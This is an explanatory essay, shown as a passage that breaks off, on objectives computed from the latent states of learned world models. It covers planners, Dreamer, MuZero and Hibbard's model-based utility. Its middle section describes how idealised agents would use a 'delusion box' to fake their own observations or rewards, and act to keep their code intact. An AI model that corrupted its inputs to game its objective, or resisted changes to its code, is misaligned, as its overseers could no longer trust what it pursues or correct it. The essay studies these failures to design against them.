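# Objectives defined on the latent states of learned world models

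## World models, latent states and the places an objective can attach

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. An agent can use one to compare courses of action before taking any of them, or to practise inside the model before acting. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to control theorists of the 1960s and 1970s, who mostly worked with equations or hand-built simulators. Today's world models learn their predictions from raw data such as video. Many of them compress each situation into a latent state, a vector or set of codes that no engineer designed, and predict how that state will change rather than predicting in physical units such as metres or kilograms.

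An agent also needs an objective. If it predicts latent states, the objective can conveniently be defined on them too, so that the agent looks for actions that lead to latent states with good scores. Researchers have proposed several sources for these scores, and they disagree about how closely a good score reflects the world outside the agent.

### Agents, rewards and what a camera misses

A robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table into a marked corner, and its only view comes from a camera above the table. The arm is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop the agent runs. The agent keeps an internal state, and its policy, a rule that takes the internal state and returns an action, selects the next small movement. The environment responds with an observation, here a new camera image, and the agent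 updates its internal state and repeats the loop. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for finding a good policy in such a loop.

Good by what standard? The usual answer is a reward, a number that measures how good it is to take a given action in a given state: say 1 when the block comes to rest in the corner and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the return, which adds up the present reward and all later ones and shrinks the distant ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

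Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Control theorists state the same problem as minimising costs rather than maximising rewards. Work on world models uses both conventions, which differ only in sign.

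For latent objectives, it matters a great deal whether the environment or the agent computes the reward. The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model, obscures this question by treating the reward as an output of the environment. In Murphy's diagram of a small agent in a big world, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its internal state with its goal. The diagram is closer to the truth for a robot, because a table does not emit a reward when a block reaches its target corner, and something has to observe the table and decide whether the block is there.

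The arm has only its camera for that. A single frame doesn't show speed, the arm sometimes hides the block, and no image shows the block's weight. Researchers call this partial observability. As a result, different situations can produce the same picture. Murphy's example is a view of a door in a maze, which could belong to many places, each calling for a different action. The ideal remedy is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible condition of the world given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent knows how the world works, the belief state contains everything it needs to act optimally, but Murphy calls computing it "wildly intractable".

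### Encoder and predictor

A learned latent state is the affordable substitute. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, defines it as a learned function of the agent's whole history, zₜ = φ(hₜ), where the history hₜ contains every observation and action so far. Simple systems often shorten the history to one image or a few, and two networks then do the work. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write them as

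zₜ = enc(oₜ)  and  ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ).

The encoder turns the camera image oₜ into the latent state zₜ. The predictor takes zₜ and an action aₜ and forecasts the next latent state, ẑₜ₊₁, where the hat marks a forecast. Training needs only recordings of the arm pushing the block. For each recorded movement, the encoder also processes the real next image, and training adjusts the networks to bring the forecast and the latent state of the real image closer together. To forecast further ahead, the predictor takes its own forecast as the next input. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines an N-step rollout as N applications of the predictor in a row.

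These equations don't specify what the numbers in zₜ represent or how many there are. *LeWorldModel* builds its latent state from a single vector of 192 numbers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use a ready-made image encoder that returns 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, for a total of more than 300,000 numbers, about twice as many as the colour image contains. In both cases, the entries have no labels such as "left edge of the block".

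The information the codes keep depends on the training objective. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) sorts world models by the space in which they predict. Latent-dynamics models predict how a compact state changes over time, often with a decoder that can turn the state back into an image. Video-generating models predict pixels, or tokens that stand for them, and a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only the representation of what comes next. Kim adds that a state good enough for prediction need not be good enough for control. Suppose the block has felt on one side and the task requires that side to face down. From above, the block may look and slide the same either way up. A latent state can then be enough to predict every future image without encoding which way up the block is, even though the reward depends on it.

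If training only minimizes the error in predicting latent states, the encoder can make the predictions perfect by mapping every image to the same vector. This is called representation collapse, and *LeWorldModel* includes a second training term solely to prevent it.

### Planning: search at the moment of decision

Maes and colleagues stress in *stable-worldmodel* that a world model is not itself a policy. It makes predictions, and something else must choose the actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that search over imagined action sequences when they make a decision from agents that train a policy on imagined experience beforehand.

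The search procedure is called the planner, and a common choice is the cross-entropy method. *stable-worldmodel* counts at least five recent world-model papers that re-implemented it independently. Suppose a plan for the block consists of six movements. The planner begins with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over six-movement plans, wide enough to cover almost anything the arm could do, and draws a few hundred plans from it. For each plan, the predictor rolls forward from the current latent state to the one after the sixth movement, and a cost function assigns a number to that final latent state. The planner keeps the few plans with the lowest cost, refits the Gaussian to them and draws again. With each round, the distribution narrows around one promising plan.

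*Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives typical settings for Push-T, a simulated version of the block task on a flat canvas. The planner draws 300 plans in each round, keeps 10 and runs 30 rounds. It therefore evaluates its objective 9,000 times to produce one six-step plan before the arm moves.

The planner uses only the value of the cost for each candidate. In *stable-worldmodel*, any world model that provides a function returning a cost works with any of the planners. That function defines the agent's objective, so replacing it can make the same planner and world model push the block into a different corner or off the table.

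Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, because each step inherits the errors of the one before. Model-predictive control limits the effect of these errors. The agent carries out only the first action of its plan, or the first few in some versions, then looks at the table again, encodes the new image and replans. A longer horizon lets the agent consider more of the consequences of its actions, but it also enlarges the space to search and gives errors more steps to build up.

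Even with replanning, an agent can choose badly, because each plan fixes its actions in advance and ignores what the agent will observe on the way. In an example from Murphy, one first move leads to a certain reward of 20. The other leads with equal probability to one of two states. In each state, one follow-up move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, and the right move differs between the two states. Every fixed plan that starts with the gamble averages 15, so the planner chooses the 20. An agent that planned to observe its state before choosing the second move would get 30 every time. The model and reward are both correct here, so the loss comes only from the form of the search.

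### Imagination training: practice inside the model

Running thousands of rollouts before every movement takes time, so imagination training uses the world model to train a policy in advance. The agent encodes a real image into a starting latent state. The policy picks an action, the predictor returns the next latent state, and a reward head (a network) predicts the reward from the latent state. After a number of these steps, the learning algorithm computes returns along the imagined trajectory and adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. The arm then runs the improved policy on the real table, the new recordings improve the world model, and the cycle repeats.

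Wang and colleagues credit Ha and Schmidhuber with the pattern of training a policy inside a learned latent space. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system combined an image compressor, a recurrent network that predicted the next compressed state, and a small linear controller trained inside the learned model. The Dreamer agents developed this approach further. Sutton's Dyna (1990), an earlier related method, trains its policy on both real and imagined experience.

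After imagination training, the policy acts without running the model forward, though a policy that reads latent states, as Dreamer's does, still needs the networks that produce them. A planner evaluates its cost at every decision, so a designer can change the cost between decisions. Imagination training instead builds the objective into the policy's parameters, so it cannot simply be removed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that a new goal may leave the learned dynamics usable but still require changes to reward predictors, value functions or policies.

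Some agents combine the two by planning a short way ahead and adding a learned estimate of the value beyond the planning horizon. That estimate is also computed from a latent state, and it encodes part of the objective.

### Four sources of an objective

However the agent uses its model, some function has to turn latent states into a number. For the block, that function could come from four places.

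A sensor in the corner, or a person with a button, can give the arm a reward of 1 each time the block arrives. The agent stores the reward with the observations from the same moment and trains a reward head to predict it from the latent state. The planner or policy then uses the head's output, because an imagined push doesn't trigger the sensor. This output is an extrapolation for table arrangements that never came with a recorded reward. Dreamer and MuZero both learn such a predictor.

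The arm might instead get no outside reward and take its objective from the condition of its own model, without reference to the marked corner. Murphy classifies these intrinsic objectives under reward-free reinforcement learning. One kind scores an action by how badly the predictor forecasts its outcome, or by how much the outcome would improve the predictor. The arm would then try pushes it has never made, and perhaps tip the block on its edge. Another kind, empowerment, scores how much control the agent has over what happens next. The arm would then tend to stay close to the block, where its movements have the most effect.

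A photograph can also specify the task. Someone places the block in the corner and takes a picture, and the encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding z*. The cost of a plan is the squared distance between the forecast final latent state and that embedding:

C = ‖ẑ − z*‖².

Changing the target corner requires a new photograph but no new training, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos see as the advantage over reward predictors. But the photograph also shows the arm, so a planner that minimises C will steer the arm toward its position in the photograph. The same issue arises in the Push-T benchmark, where *Search or Scoring?* reports success for the block alone separately from the official criterion, which also requires the pusher to end in its own target position.

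The remaining option is a cost that a designer writes by hand, or trains once and then freezes so that later learning cannot alter it. In the block example, it might be a penalty that grows as the arm nears the edge of the table. Such a penalty is easy to write when the state is a list of coordinates, but when the state is 192 unlabelled numbers, the designer first needs a readout, a small network that estimates the arm's position from the latent state. The penalty can be no more accurate than the readout. Designers can also combine sources, for instance by adding a frozen penalty to the distance from a goal embedding.

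### What the number is about

In all of these cases, the block enters the calculation only at the start, as pixels. The encoder turns the pixels into codes, the predictor turns those codes into further codes, and a final function turns these into the number used to choose the arm's actions. The agent therefore optimises a number computed from its own codes, which raises the question of what makes that number about the world.

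In a simulator, an outsider can check the result against the block's true position. *Search or Scoring?* counts the block as delivered if it ends within 20 units of its goal position, on a 512 by 512 canvas, and within 20 degrees of its goal angle. The planner's cost is defined on latent states, so it can disagree with this test. Mylonas and Spyropoulos write that, with a goal image, a low latent cost helps only if it indicates progress that the agent can really make. On a real table, nobody knows the block's exact position unless they install another instrument to measure it.

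Researchers suspect that a cost computed on latent states can fail to track the physical situation in three ways. In representation drift, further learning changes which latent state stands for a given situation, so a cost frozen last month may now score a different arrangement of objects on the table. In model exploitation, the search considers thousands of candidate plans and settles on one whose forecast looks good only because the predictor is wrong about it. An unanchored goal depends only on the agent's observations or internal codes, so a photograph of the block in its corner, held in front of the camera, would satisfy it as well as the block would.

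## The view from universal-agent theory: compute utility from the inferred model of the environment

In 2011 and 2012, theorists studied a version of the problem of the photograph in front of the camera using idealised agents, with no cameras or neural networks. These agents have unlimited computing power and build the best model that the evidence allows, so a weak network can't explain their failures. They can still go wrong if their objective is computed directly from sensor readings instead of from the model.

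### AIXI: every program is a candidate world

The standard agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI sends actions to an unknown environment and receives percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that takes in actions and puts out percepts as a candidate for the environment. A program q that is |q| bits long gets the prior weight 2^(−|q|), so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. When a percept arrives, every program that would have put out something else drops out. The probability of a history h of actions and percepts is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

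ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over all programs q that put out the percepts in h when given the actions in h.

AIXI uses these weights to compute the expected sum of future rewards for each possible action, assuming it will pick the best action again after each later percept. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the mixture of programs AIXI's "world model", which fits because the mixture predicts what follows from each action. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as an upper limit because it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

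The objective uses very little of this model. AIXI's utility at time t is the reward in the latest percept, u(h) = rₜ. One candidate program might simulate a table, an arm and a block in full detail and another might not, but the formula uses only the percepts each program outputs, so what a program represents internally doesn't affect how much AIXI values the outcome.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents like AIXI a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before receiving them. On the table, the arm might slide a photograph under the camera, or press the corner sensor with its own gripper. The inner environment outputs an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and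 the code for d. At the start, d leaves the observation unchanged.

An agent that maximises reward can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on p, its estimate of the probability that the environment contains such a box, and on r̄, the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p × 1, which allows for earning nothing if there is no box. Honest work is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

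p > p·r̄ + (1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.6 when the box exists, the box is certain to be worth more once p, the probability that it exists, exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At p = 0.75, the box is worth at least 0.75 and honest work at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. At p = 0.65, the box is worth at least 0.65 and honest work at most 0.74, so the bounds don't show which is better. A real agent would probably switch to the box at a lower p, because the upper bound assumes that honest work yields the maximum reward of 1 when there is no box. If honest work yielded 0.6 whether or not a box existed, the agent would switch at p = 0.6.

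Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make p as high as the argument needs. Exploration makes the problem worse here, because an agent that knows more about an environment containing a box is more certain that the box will work. The argument holds for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's preference for short programs, so improving the world model doesn't remove the problem.

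An agent that seeks a goal has an even lower threshold when the goal is a condition on its observations. Here, utility is 1 when the goal is reached and halves with each step of delay. If the box can produce the required observations in n steps and reaching the goal without it takes m steps, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2^(n − m). Suppose the goal is to see the block in the corner. If moving the block there takes six steps and showing a photograph of it there takes one, the threshold is 2^(−5), or about 3 per cent.

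They also consider an agent that earns utility by predicting its next input correctly. This agent programs the box to produce something easy to predict. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace everything it sees, so it can no longer observe the world, whereas the reward-maximiser overwrites only the reward and still can. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, since it can learn little from a program it wrote itself.

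Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. The inequality is simple enough to check by hand. The doubtful part is the set-up, in which using the box carries no penalty and nothing can harm the agent. In the second half of the paper, they let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximiser with a box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, and it still has no use for the block.

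### Hibbard's reply: infer the program, then value its state

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) keeps the agent's decision rule but changes the source of its utility. Hibbard starts with his own motives. He can't see or hear his dogs, but he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it from a mental model that he built from observations. Watching a two-hour film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs. He suggests that an artificial agent could likewise compute its utility from its learned model of the environment.

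The computation has two steps. The agent first looks for the single most probable program given its history:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|).

Unlike the deterministic programs in the AIXI mixture, these programs can make random choices, so one program can model a random environment. Hibbard illustrates P(h | q) with a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, regardless of the agent's actions. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin would produce them with probability 0.125, so after these three observations the agent would choose a fair-coin program if it were even one bit shorter. The agent would need more data to tell the two apart.

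The most probable program q has internal states, and a run of it passes through a sequence of them, which Hibbard calls z. The designer defines utility on these sequences as well as on the visible history. The agent usually can't tell which sequence has occurred, so it averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over the state histories z.

Suppose the program has a variable for whether the block is in the corner. The arm is hiding the block from the camera, but the history makes it 90 per cent likely that the block is there. If utility is 1 when the block is in the corner and 0 otherwise, then u(h) = 0.9. The value depends on all the evidence about the block, not just the current camera image.

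An agent can't compute utility from a model before it has learned one. Hibbard therefore gives it a temporary training utility that drives it to explore, and switches to the intended utility after a set number of steps or once the model predicts accurately enough. In many real settings the agent would have to keep learning after the switch, alternating between the two utilities.

### Two small worlds, each with a box

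Both of his examples contain a delusion box, a switch that lets the agent replace its observations with values it chooses.

In one of them, the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true a step earlier, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. The agent never observes r, and it observes s and v only while the switch is off. The designer doesn't yet know what the agent's model will look like, so the utility function identifies the variable by description. Utility is 1 when the agent's action variable a equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

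The agent can work out that a hidden variable exists. Apart from rare flips, the two visible variables run through a cycle of seven pairs. In that cycle (true, false) is followed once by (false, false) and once by (true, true), so the next pair must also depend on something the agent can't see. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been had the switch stayed off, which means that the world kept running behind the box. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules matched the cycle. He argues that the agent will very likely learn this model, and proves that, given the model, it will leave the switch off.

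In his proof, the agent's utility is the probability that its guess about r is right. Observations of s and v keep its estimate of r accurate, while the values it could write into its own observations carry no information about r. Each step spent using the box adds a 1 per cent chance that the sequence has broken unnoticed. If the switch is always on, the agent's guesses approach chance and its utility falls towards 0.5.

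Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the example and says that an agent with the switch off would estimate r correctly 99 per cent of the time. His own equations give 100 per cent, because r is the previous value of s, which the agent has already seen. The 99 per cent applies to the step after a single use of the box. His conclusion still holds, because honest observation still does better.

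The other example shows the difference from an observation-based objective more clearly, because the agent can see the variable that matters, s. This variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. Utility is 1 when the agent's previous action matches the current s, so the agent has to predict s. It is certain on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average utility of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the switch always on, its average utility is 0.5.

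If the designer had instead written "1 when the previous action equals the present observation", the agent could turn the switch on, set the observation to whatever it had just done, and score 1 at every step. The two objectives agree whenever the switch is off. The agent can tell them apart because it has learned that the observation returns to its old value after a period behind the box. Some other variable must have stored that value, and the description "the environment variable that is observed" refers to that variable.

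In both cases the agent keeps its view of the world because better estimates allow better choices. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has a perfect model of it, because the agent can then predict everything without observing. In 2015 he answered that the real universe is fundamentally random. Even in the deterministic case, the agent would merely be indifferent to the box, since fake observations add nothing to its utility either.

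### What the scheme takes for granted

Hibbard acknowledges that he shows his point by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The examples are also easy cases, because the agent's actions don't affect the three environment variables and the agent learns how the box works by trying it during training, before the real utility takes over. An agent that first encountered a means of deception after training would have to rely on a model learned without data on its effects.

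The designer writes the utility function before the model exists, so it has to begin as a specification that an algorithm later matches to some structure in the learned program. Hibbard distinguishes environments the designer knows completely, such as chess, from those the designer knows in part, such as the physical world, and those about which nobody knows anything. His scheme is impossible in the last case. In the physical world, a specification might consist of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. His example is a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health among the structures it has learned. He assumes that algorithms can do this and leaves the details aside.

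The match can also fail. If the three-variable world had contained no hidden variable, or two of them, the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" would have had no referent or an ambiguous one. The agent then either fails or keeps learning in case a suitable structure turns up. If it keeps learning, the match may also change, which is a form of what Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

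Finding the model is itself hard. No known algorithm finds the most probable program, and infinitely many wrong programs can fit a finite history by coincidence. Hibbard would settle for a good program found by a limited search, but any errors in that model would carry over to the utility. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his proposal requires an accurate model. He replies that agents without one have simpler troubles. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is partly fair, but a mistake about a pistol shows up quickly. A utility function attached to the wrong variable could go unnoticed for a long time, because the agent would pursue the wrong thing competently.

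He also proves that an agent of this kind won't rewrite its own utility function, assuming that it changes itself only for a strict gain and that the environment can't alter its code. The proof applies to other utility functions too. By 2015 he had seen that the agent's definition has to include updates to its utility function, because a better model should bring a better one. But an agent that maximises its current, approximate utility might calculate that it should remove those updates.

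### Models chosen to predict, utilities left to chance

The search selects a program for being short and making the observed history likely, whether or not it contains the variables that the utility function refers to. The earlier block with felt on one side, for example, looks and slides the same either way up. The shortest program that predicts the camera images has no variable for the felt, since one would add length without improving any prediction. A utility function about the felt would therefore have no matching variable in the program, however long the agent watched.

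The difficulty grows when the world is too complex for the agent to model exactly, as any real world is. The agent then keeps the approximation that best predicts its inputs, which may still have large errors in the parts that matter for utility. Two programs might predict equally well while one represents the table as particles and the other as a few moving shapes, and the designer can't know in advance which one the utility function will have to read. The objection is weaker for things people recognise by sight, such as a block in a corner, because a good predictor of images has to keep track of them, but it is still strong for John Smith's health.

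An agent can avoid relying on a single environment program by considering many at once. Alex Mennen's post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) defines utility on pairs of an environment program and a sequence of actions. The agent sums U(q, actions) × 2^(−|q|) over every program that fits its history, so slightly less probable programs still affect its choice. Mennen concludes that such an agent is in no danger of corrupting its own inputs, and that U only has to compute everything that happens in a given program and evaluate how desirable it is. But this makes the matching problem larger, because U must evaluate every possible program, including those whose inner workings no designer could interpret.

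Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI in a different direction by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history of actions and percepts. Continuity roughly means that events in the far future can change the utility only a little. Without it there may be no best policy. For example, if acting at time t gives utility 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better. Their utility functions depend only on the history, not on a program's internal state.

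Formally, Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history, because the agent infers both the program and the probabilities of its states from h. He stresses that it uses the agent's actions as well as its observations, so he sees no contradiction with the delusion-box results, which concern utilities computed from observations alone. The model is therefore useful mainly as a way to specify the function. Mennen points out that a designer who defines utility directly on histories could penalise actions that look like self-delusion, but the list of actions would have to be exactly right, because the agent would exploit any gap. Defining utility on a model removes the need for this list if the designer can identify the right variable.

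### From programs to networks

Other agents in this field learn networks from data and have no program to read. The table compares the parts of the 2012 scheme with their counterparts in these agents.

| Part | Model-based utility function | Deep agent | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One program that can include chance | Encoder and predictor networks | Close in role |
| State | Probabilities over the program's state histories | Latent state, often a single vector | Partial |
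| Basis for choosing the model | Fit to the observations, and short length | Mostly prediction error | Close, with the same weakness |
| Objective | Specification matched to a variable | Reward label, goal image or frozen cost | Weak |
| Reason to keep observing | Later actions can depend on later observations | Absent if the planner fixes its actions in advance | Often missing |

In a learned world model, a network takes the place of the program, and its latent state takes the place of z. However, an encoder that returns a single vector cannot directly express that the block is 90 per cent likely to be in the corner. Either kind of model can fail to represent the felt.

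The specification is much harder to carry over. In the three-variable world, "the variable that is not observed" identifies exactly one item. A latent state has no such items, so the specification has to be matched through a trained readout. A goal image is closest to one of Hibbard's specifications, which could include pictures. But his agent would use a picture to find the block among the structures in its model, while the usual latent cost compares the whole scene, including the arm. A reward label is less similar, because although a reward head reads the latent state, it is trained on a recorded signal, and if the agent has corrupted that signal, the head learns the corrupted values. A frozen cost reads the model's state, as u_q does, but it remains tied to one encoder's codes, whereas Hibbard's agent can match its specification again when the model changes.

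The argument against self-delusion also depends on how the agent plans. Hibbard's agent values a clear view because its calculation lets each later action depend on what it has observed by then. A cross-entropy planner that fixes six movements in advance does not count this benefit. In the three-variable world, it would give a plan the same score with the switch on or off, because its guesses about r would be the same in both cases. A deep agent could therefore have an accurate model and an objective defined on the right variable, and still have no reason to keep the camera uncovered.

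## The view behind Dreamer and MuZero: let the environment's reward define the objective

In Hibbard's approach, the designer has to describe a variable in advance and rely on an algorithm to find it in the learned model. The best-known agents with learned world models don't need this step. Their designers attach a reward to events in the environment, and the reward head learns to predict it from the latent state, so nobody has to know which of the codes stands for the block.

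In this view, the designer defines success in the terms of the task, such as a point in a video game, a win at Go or a signal from the sensor in the corner of the table. The world model only compresses what the agent observes and predicts what comes next, so one design can serve very different tasks. Acting in the environment then corrects mistakes. Suppose the reward head wrongly predicts a reward for tipping the block on its edge. The policy learns in imagination to tip the block, the arm tips it on the real table, and no reward arrives. Training on the recording of that attempt improves the reward head. The agent therefore soon collects evidence about any error that attracts the policy, whereas a frozen cost function stays wrong until somebody notices.

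This approach works only if the latent state retains the information the reward depends on, the reward head predicts the reward accurately from that state, and the agent keeps acting in the real environment.

### What a Dreamer agent learns about the world

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and co-workers have developed since 2019. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced the first of them, and DreamerV2, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 followed in 2020, 2023 and 2025. The first three share a type of world model called the recurrent state-space model. As Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, set it out for DreamerV3, it has six parts:

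- sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- reward head: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- continuation head: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- decoder: ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sign ~ means that the value on the left is drawn from a probability distribution that the network outputs. The latent state is the pair (hₜ, zₜ). The recurrent part, hₜ, carries memory from step to step, so it can hold the position of a block that the arm is hiding. The other part, zₜ, adds what the current image shows. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, in which zₜ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it can carry at most 160 bits about an image. The dynamics predictor predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. Imagination depends on this prediction because an imagined push produces no image.

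Training adjusts all six networks together on sequences from the agent's stored experience. The prediction loss adds up three errors: how badly the decoder reconstructs the image, how badly the reward head predicts the recorded reward, and how badly the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on. Two more terms tie the encoder and the dynamics predictor together:

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

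representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes, q, is from the dynamics predictor's, p. Suppose the encoder gives one code a probability of nearly 1, the predictor gives it 1/4, and the two agree on everything else. The divergence is then about ln 4, or 1.39 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the enclosed quantity as a constant. The dynamics loss therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, while the representation loss moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The representation loss has only a tenth of the weight, so that the encoder doesn't discard too much information to make its codes predictable. Both losses stop affecting training when the divergence falls below 1 nat. This would happen if the predictor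 had given the code a probability of 1/2, since the divergence would then be 0.69 nats.

The reward contributes only one number per step to this loss, while a 64 by 64 greyscale image in DreamerV2 contributes 4,096 pixels. Larger rewards don't offset this imbalance, at least in DreamerV3, where the reward head assigns probabilities to a series of increasingly widely spaced values and predicts their weighted average. The strength of the training signal therefore depends on the probabilities and hardly at all on whether the reward was 1 or 300.

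### Practising on imagined rewards

Dreamer trains a policy network, called the actor, and a critic network that estimates the value of a latent state. To train them, the agent takes latent states from its stored experience and rolls the world model forward from each for about 15 steps. At each imagined step, the reward head predicts a reward and the continuation head predicts the probability that the episode continues. The rollout receives no signal from the environment. In the Atari experiments, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states and 50 million real inputs, so nearly all the rewards used to train its policy came from the reward head.

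Many tasks run far longer than 15 steps, and the critic has to account for whatever would come after the rollout ends. Dreamer combines the imagined rewards and the critic's estimates in a λ-return, which it computes backwards from the last imagined state:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

At the last state of the rollout, the λ-return equals the critic's estimate. The factor cₜ is the predicted probability of continuing, and λ sets how much the return relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic. With λ = 0, the return uses one imagined reward and then the critic's estimate. With λ = 1, it adds up imagined rewards to the end of the rollout. DreamerV2 uses λ = 0.95.

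This example uses three imagined pushes of the block, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8 to keep the arithmetic short. The block reaches the corner on the third push, so the reward head predicts 0, 0 and 1, and the episode continues throughout. The critic assigns a value of 0.6 to the state after the first push, 0.7 after the second, and 0 after the third, where no further reward is available.

R₄ = 0

R₃ = 1 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0] = 1

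R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1] ≈ 0.85

R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.846] ≈ 0.72

The imagined reward alone, discounted over two steps, would give 0.81, and the critic's estimate after one step would give 0.54. The λ-return lies between them at 0.72, and training moves the critic's estimate for the first state towards it. If that estimate was 0.5, the push led to a higher return than the critic predicted, so training makes the push more likely.

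Now suppose the reward head misses the arrival and predicts 0 on the third push. The same calculation gives R₁ ≈ 0.20, which is below 0.5, so training makes the push less likely even though the block went into the corner in both rollouts. Actor training doesn't distinguish a missed reward from a failed push.

The gradients that train the behaviour don't change the representation. In DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues hold the world model fixed while they train the actor and critic. The original Dreamer passes gradients back through the imagined states to calculate how an early action affects later value, but uses them to update only the actor's parameters. If training for a higher predicted return could also change the encoder or the reward head, the easiest way to raise that return might be to change what the latent codes mean. With the world model fixed, the actor can raise it only by choosing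 different actions.

DreamerV3 slightly loosens the separation between learning the world model and learning behavior. Its critic also learns from replayed sequences and their recorded rewards, which Hafner and colleagues added for environments where rewards are hard to predict. They list value-prediction gradients among the signals that shape the latent state. These gradients are less of a danger than they may seem, because they push the model toward accurate estimates of the return rather than high ones.

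The family has a strong performance record. In 2019 the first Dreamer averaged 823 points over 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million environment steps. PlaNet, an earlier agent that planned with the same kind of world model, averaged 332, and the best agent without a model needed 100 million steps to reach 786. DreamerV2's median score across 55 Atari games was 2.15 times a professional gamer's, compared with 1.47 times for Rainbow, a leading agent without a world model. Both were trained on 200 million frames. DreamerV3 used a single configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains.

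DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play. Hafner and colleagues trained each DreamerV3 agent on one graphics processor for nine days, and all of them found diamonds within 100 million steps. The designer helped by rewarding a sequence of 12 items leading to the diamond, but did not have to specify what any of those items looks like in the latent state.

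### MuZero: a latent state with no image to reconstruct

Dreamer's decoder makes the latent state account for the whole image, including parts that have no bearing on reward. The agent that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented has no decoder. MuZero consists of three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

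pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is MuZero's latent state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value v.

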